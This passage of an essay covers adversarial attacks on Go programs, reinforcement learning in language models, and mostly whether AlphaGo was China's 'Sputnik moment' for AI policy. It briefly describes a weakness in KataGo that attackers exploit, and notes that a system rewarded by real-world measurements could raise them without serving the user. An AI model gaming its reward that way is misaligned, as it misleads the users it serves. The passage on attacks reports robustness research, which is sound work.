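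In 2022, Wang and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that this had happened to KataGo. They trained a second program only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be far stronger than any human. The attacker was so bad at Go that ordinary amateurs could beat it. Its main trick was to let KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surround that ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

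Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play. The trick also worked on other leading Go programs. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so outsiders could not test the trick on it. But KataGo learns by a version of the same loop, and nothing in that loop rules out the same weakness in AlphaZero.

KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training, which helped against the original attacker but not against new ones. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences: training on positions that people had constructed, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different kind of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained against it, and most of the attacks that worked reliably were again variations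 on the ring. Such a problem should be easy to fix in Go, because the rules are exact and the supply of practice games is unlimited. The failure is a warning against assuming that a program with very good average performance has no elementary gaps.

### What general-purpose models learned from

The AI systems that later became useful across many tasks started from human writing rather than random play. OpenAI, Google and others trained large language models to predict the next word in enormous collections of text, then used reinforcement learning to make their answers more helpful. This is closer to the first AlphaGo, which imitated people before it practised alone, than to AlphaGo Zero. It also fits badly with "algorithms over data and compute", since the developers used far more data and compute. Hsu's February 2017 forecast about language was more accurate. ChatGPT appeared less than six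 years later, and Hsu was still talking about the "geometry of thought" when he later lectured on language models.

Reinforcement learning took on a larger role once developers found tasks with answers that a computer could check. *DeepSeek-R1*, a January 2025 paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, described a model called R1-Zero. The company took a model that had already learned from text, gave it mathematics and programming problems without worked examples, and rewarded it mainly for correct final answers. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. It also began to write longer solutions and go back over its own steps without being shown how.

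DeepSeek also tried AlphaGo's tree search but could not get it to work at scale. A model that writes text picks from many thousands of word fragments at every step, far more than the moves open to a Go player, and a solution can run to thousands of steps. The company also found it hard to train a good equivalent of the value network, because it is difficult to tell from half a solution whether the rest will succeed. R1-Zero therefore relies on practice and a clear result, as AlphaZero did, but lacks the search that gave AlphaZero a better target for every move.

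Silver still thinks that learning from experience will matter most in the end. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), which he wrote with Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues that human data is running out as a source of progress and can't take a system far beyond what people already know. One of its examples is AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for proving theorems, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs from human mathematicians and generated another hundred million through practice. Software checks every step of a formal proof, so formal mathematics, like Go, has fixed rules and a clear result. For tasks without a checker, Silver and Sutton suggest rewards based on measurements from the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results. A system can improve these measurements without doing what the user wanted. AlphaZero never had this problem because DeepMind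 only wanted it to win.

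## AlphaGo as China's "Sputnik moment"

In a popular account of how China came to take AI seriously, AlphaGo's matches were the country's "Sputnik moment", a shock that convinces a country it is behind and gets it to mobilise. The term refers to 4 October 1957, when the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik 1, into orbit and Americans worried that a rival had overtaken them. Within a year Congress had created NASA and approved money for teaching science and mathematics, and in 1969 Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon.

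Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China who now runs a venture capital fund in Beijing, did the most to popularize the comparison between AlphaGo and Sputnik. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, he wrote that people in Beijing's technology district took AlphaGo's victories as "both a challenge and an inspiration". He conceded that the excitement "didn't quite rival" the American reaction to Sputnik. His fund invests in Chinese AI companies, so he saw the boom from inside and had a financial stake in it.

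Several American writers on China have since given similar accounts. The political scientist Susan Shirk calls AlphaGo's win a Sputnik moment for Chinese leaders in her book *Overreach* (2022), according to a reader's report in American Go E-Journal's *Go Spotting* (2023). The Belfer Center at Harvard and the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, both date the Sputnik moment to the match against Lee Sedol in March 2016. Kai-Fu Lee opens instead with Ke Jie's defeat in May 2017, though he says the "fever" began with the earlier match. The choice matters because the Chinese government published its national AI plan sixteen months after Lee Sedol lost but less than two months after Ke did.

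Hsu's known posts about AlphaGo do not call it China's "Sputnik moment". He quoted Ke Jie twice in 2017, both times for what Ke's losses implied about human knowledge of Go. When he looked back at the matches in May 2020, he again wrote about the program, not China. He used the phrase in 2018 and 2025, but both times he meant that the United States needed a jolt.

### The public reaction

According to Kai-Fu Lee, AlphaGo's five games against Lee Sedol drew more than 280 million viewers in China, about a fifth of the population. RealKM's *How Google’s AlphaGo Beat a Go World Champion* puts the Chinese audience for a single game at 60 million, against 100,000 for the English-language stream. Five games at 60 million each would come to 300 million, so the 280 million figure may count people once for each game they watched.

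The result seems to have been a surprise. The Belfer Center says that most Chinese people had remained confident that no machine could beat a Go champion. Fortune (2016) reported that, about two weeks after the match, a Chinese team was planning to challenge AlphaGo by the end of the year. Elsa Kania, who studies the Chinese military, wrote the following June that the team had apparently not done so.

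It's harder to tell whether the audience felt China had lost something. Lee Sedol is Korean, and even Ke Jie talked mostly about people and computers. In remarks Hsu quoted in *AI knows best*, Ke complained that "AlphaGo is improving too fast" and said he would concentrate on human opponents in future. Chinese internet users mostly rallied behind him, and Sixth Tone reported that they called him "a hero" whatever the result. Americans in 1957 had a more direct reason to be afraid, since a rocket that can launch a satellite can also carry a nuclear warhead.

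Most people in China could not watch Ke's games live. Kania (2017), in *AlphaGo and Beyond*, quotes a censorship instruction to Chinese websites that the match "may not be broadcast live in any form and without exception". DeepMind streamed it in Mandarin on YouTube, but China blocks YouTube. Chinese fans suspected that the problem was Google, according to Design World, because the company had closed its Chinese search site in 2010 in a row over censorship and cyberattacks. Kania also thought this possible. It fits the evidence better than the explanation that officials wanted to hide the defeat of the country's best player by a foreign machine, because official media covered the match extensively. The ban makes it unlikely that the Ke match shocked the public as much as the one in Seoul.

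### The State Council's plan

The usual evidence that officials acted is *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), issued by the State Council, China's cabinet. It set targets for 2020 and 2025 and aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Mozur (2017) reported in the New York Times that the government hoped to build a domestic industry worth almost $150 billion, and described the plan as a statement of intent from the top of the Chinese government.

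The State Council's notice carries the date 8 July, exactly six weeks after Ke Jie's last game, although the government only published it on 20 July. Six weeks is very little time to draft a national plan for research, industry, education and defence and get the ministries to agree on it. The government had also been working on AI policy for some time:

- **July 2015:** The State Council makes AI one of the priorities of "Internet Plus", a policy for bringing online technology into older industries.
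- **March 2016:** China's legislature approves a new five-year plan that mentions AI. The vote takes place the day after the Lee Sedol match ends, so officials had drafted the plan before it.
- **May 2016:** Four government bodies issue a three-year plan for AI, with a $15 billion target for 2018.
- **Early 2017:** The government adds AI to its science strategy for 2030, as MIT Technology Review's *China’s Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country’s AI Future* reported around the time of the Ke match.
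- **March 2017:** The premier mentions AI in his annual work report for the first time.

AlphaGo did not start Chinese AI policy, since AI was already one item on a long list in 2015. By July 2017, AI had its own national plan, aimed at leading the world. The Lee Sedol match is a more plausible influence on that plan than the Ke Jie match, which probably had little to do with it beyond giving it good publicity. A Reuters report in Fortune (2017) said that AI had moved up the policy agenda after Lee Sedol's defeat, and cited the premier's work report as a sign of this.

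The comparison with Sputnik is also consistent with earlier planning. The White House had announced an American satellite programme in July 1955, more than two years before the Soviet launch, and the United States put its own satellite in orbit by the end of January 1958. It could respond so quickly only because engineers had already done much of the work. Sputnik mainly led the government to give their work more money and urgency.

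But the order of events alone isn't enough to separate AlphaGo's influence from that of everything else that happened between 2015 and 2017. Another explanation is that Chinese officials were following the American government. The Obama administration published reports on AI in late 2016, and *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017) found the Chinese checklist "strikingly similar" to the reports' recommendations. The similarity shows that Chinese officials were paying attention to more than AlphaGo. Both explanations could still be right, since the match might have persuaded officials that AI matters and left them to look elsewhere for a policy.

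Chinese companies are also part of the explanation. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) points out that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. McDonald (2017), in *China announces goal of AI leadership by 2030*, likewise described the plan as adding political support to investment that was already growing. If the state was catching up with companies, the plan might have appeared at about the same time even if AlphaGo had lost.

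Meng's *This is China's Sputnik moment* (2023) examines the language of Chinese AI policy through official documents, news reports and fieldwork in Shenzhen and Guiyang. She argues that global capital and a development-focused state are converging in how they talk about AI. This may help explain why the Sputnik story caught on. Investors can use it to argue that the market is about to grow, and officials can use it to justify budgets, so its popularity is weak evidence of what caused the plan.

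### What the military took from the games

The most direct evidence of AlphaGo's influence comes from the Chinese military, whose thinkers discussed the program by name. Kania published her account on 5 June 2017, before the State Council's plan existed, so the plan could not have shaped her view of AlphaGo's importance. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) had usually drawn its lessons from other countries' wars, but she wrote that its thinking on AI had been "influenced not by a war but by a game." After Lee Sedol's defeat, the PLA held high-level seminars and symposiums on what AlphaGo meant.

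PLA strategists saw Go as a test of the kind of complex planning that a general does, and concluded that AI might one day take a large part in command decisions. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the military's science and technology commission, said that rapid advances in AI were taking the world into an era of "intelligentization". Some PLA writers expected a battlefield "singularity", when combat would move too fast for people to follow and keeping a human in charge of every decision would become a handicap.

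This is good evidence that AlphaGo changed what officers talked about, but seminars cost little, and Kania does not trace any weapon or budget to them. The strategists may also have generalized too far from Go, since both players see the whole board, while a commander has to work with missing and false information.

### Money and students

Investment in Chinese AI grew. Chinese AI start-ups raised nearly $5 billion in venture capital in 2017, more than American ones, according to Biometric Update. Kai-Fu Lee puts their share of the world total at 48% and says investors were responding to the government's call. But the government published its plan in the second half of July, so investors had already had more than half the year to make those deals. Lee also says some founders were "simply rebranding" their companies to catch the wave, so some of the money labelled as AI investment may have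 gone to businesses that had changed little except their description.

At Tsinghua University in Beijing, as many as 120 students turned up for a machine-learning course with 60 places. A Beijing company was selling an online class in deep learning for $131. Minlie Huang, an associate professor at Tsinghua, told MIT Technology Review that the Wuzhen event would "trigger a new round of thinking and discussion" about AI. He wanted that to include more long-term fundamental research.

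None of these figures isolates AlphaGo's contribution, because neural networks had been improving quickly since about 2012 and investors and students in many countries had noticed. *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (2017), an analysis by DigiChina, a group that translates Chinese technology policy, described a worldwide enthusiasm that had "resonated in China as much as anywhere on earth". A fair test would compare China's growth with that of countries where few people follow Go. South Korea would also be a useful case, since its champion lost the 2016 match.

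### The phrase comes back to America

Americans began speaking of their own "Sputnik moment" within months of the Chinese plan. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then head of Google's parent company, said the United States needed a national strategy for AI. Former deputy defence secretary Bob Work, who was listening, thought of Nikita Khrushchev banging his shoe at the United Nations, according to Breaking Defense's *Our Artificial Intelligence ‘Sputnik Moment’ Is Now* (2017). That same week, VentureBeat's *U.S. officials are having a Sputnik moment over AI innovation in China* (2017) called China's rapid rise the new Sputnik.

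Hsu took up Schmidt's argument in a short post on 7 February 2018, *US Needs a National AI Strategy: A Sputnik Moment?* He was worried about American universities, where, he wrote, many academics could contribute new ideas and mathematics but could not work at the frontier because they lacked the data and computing power that Google Brain and DeepMind had. He wanted national facilities for AI like those in physics, where governments pay for accelerators and telescopes that researchers from many institutions share.

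Hsu contrasted this with China, which had "a very ambitious national AI plan" to take the lead "sometime in the 2020s". The State Council's own timetable was slightly slower, with some Chinese technology leading the world by 2025 but the country as a whole not until 2030. In the post, Hsu didn't mention AlphaGo, explain why China had made the plan, or say whether he expected it to succeed.

Seven years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek gave Americans a more concrete reason to use the phrase. It released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, and shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell sharply within a week. Hsu (2025), in *US-PRC Tech War*, a Manifold episode of 30 January, spoke of "the DeepSeek R1 Sputnik moment that we just went through". Sinofsky and Casado (2025), in *DeepSeek*, wrote on 6 February that many people were already calling it a Sputnik moment.

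Hsu said in that episode that most American experts had thought China was a year or two behind, and that many now realised "there's kind of no gap". He based this on benchmark scores and his own use of the models, which he found as good as OpenAI's best widely available ones. He was also impressed that DeepSeek had used perhaps a thirtieth of the computing power of its American rivals. The cost he cited, less than $6 million, covered only the core training of one model, not the research and experiments that led up to it. As of December 2026, the best openly available models are Chinese, but they trail the strongest American ones by some months.

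His view of computing power had also changed. In 2018 he had wanted the American government to provide it for researchers. He now described China's government and leading companies planning together so that a shortage would not leave them far behind, and said he had discussed this planning with "some very high level people" on a visit to China. In the United States, OpenAI and its partners had just announced Stargate, a $500 billion project to build data centres. Hsu thought that R1's low running costs ought to change their calculations, saw no sign that they had, and called such projects "the AI infrastructure grift". The United States had responded to Sputnik by spending more, but he thought DeepSeek showed that much of the planned spending might be unnecessary.

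Others rejected the comparison. Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, argued that the comparison revealed less about DeepSeek than about "American neuroses". A year after the release, Siegler, in *DeepSought*, called it a Sputnik moment "that sputtered", though he allowed it had been a bit of a wake-up call. Cheap open models had not replaced the expensive closed ones, and the AI winter some had predicted never came.
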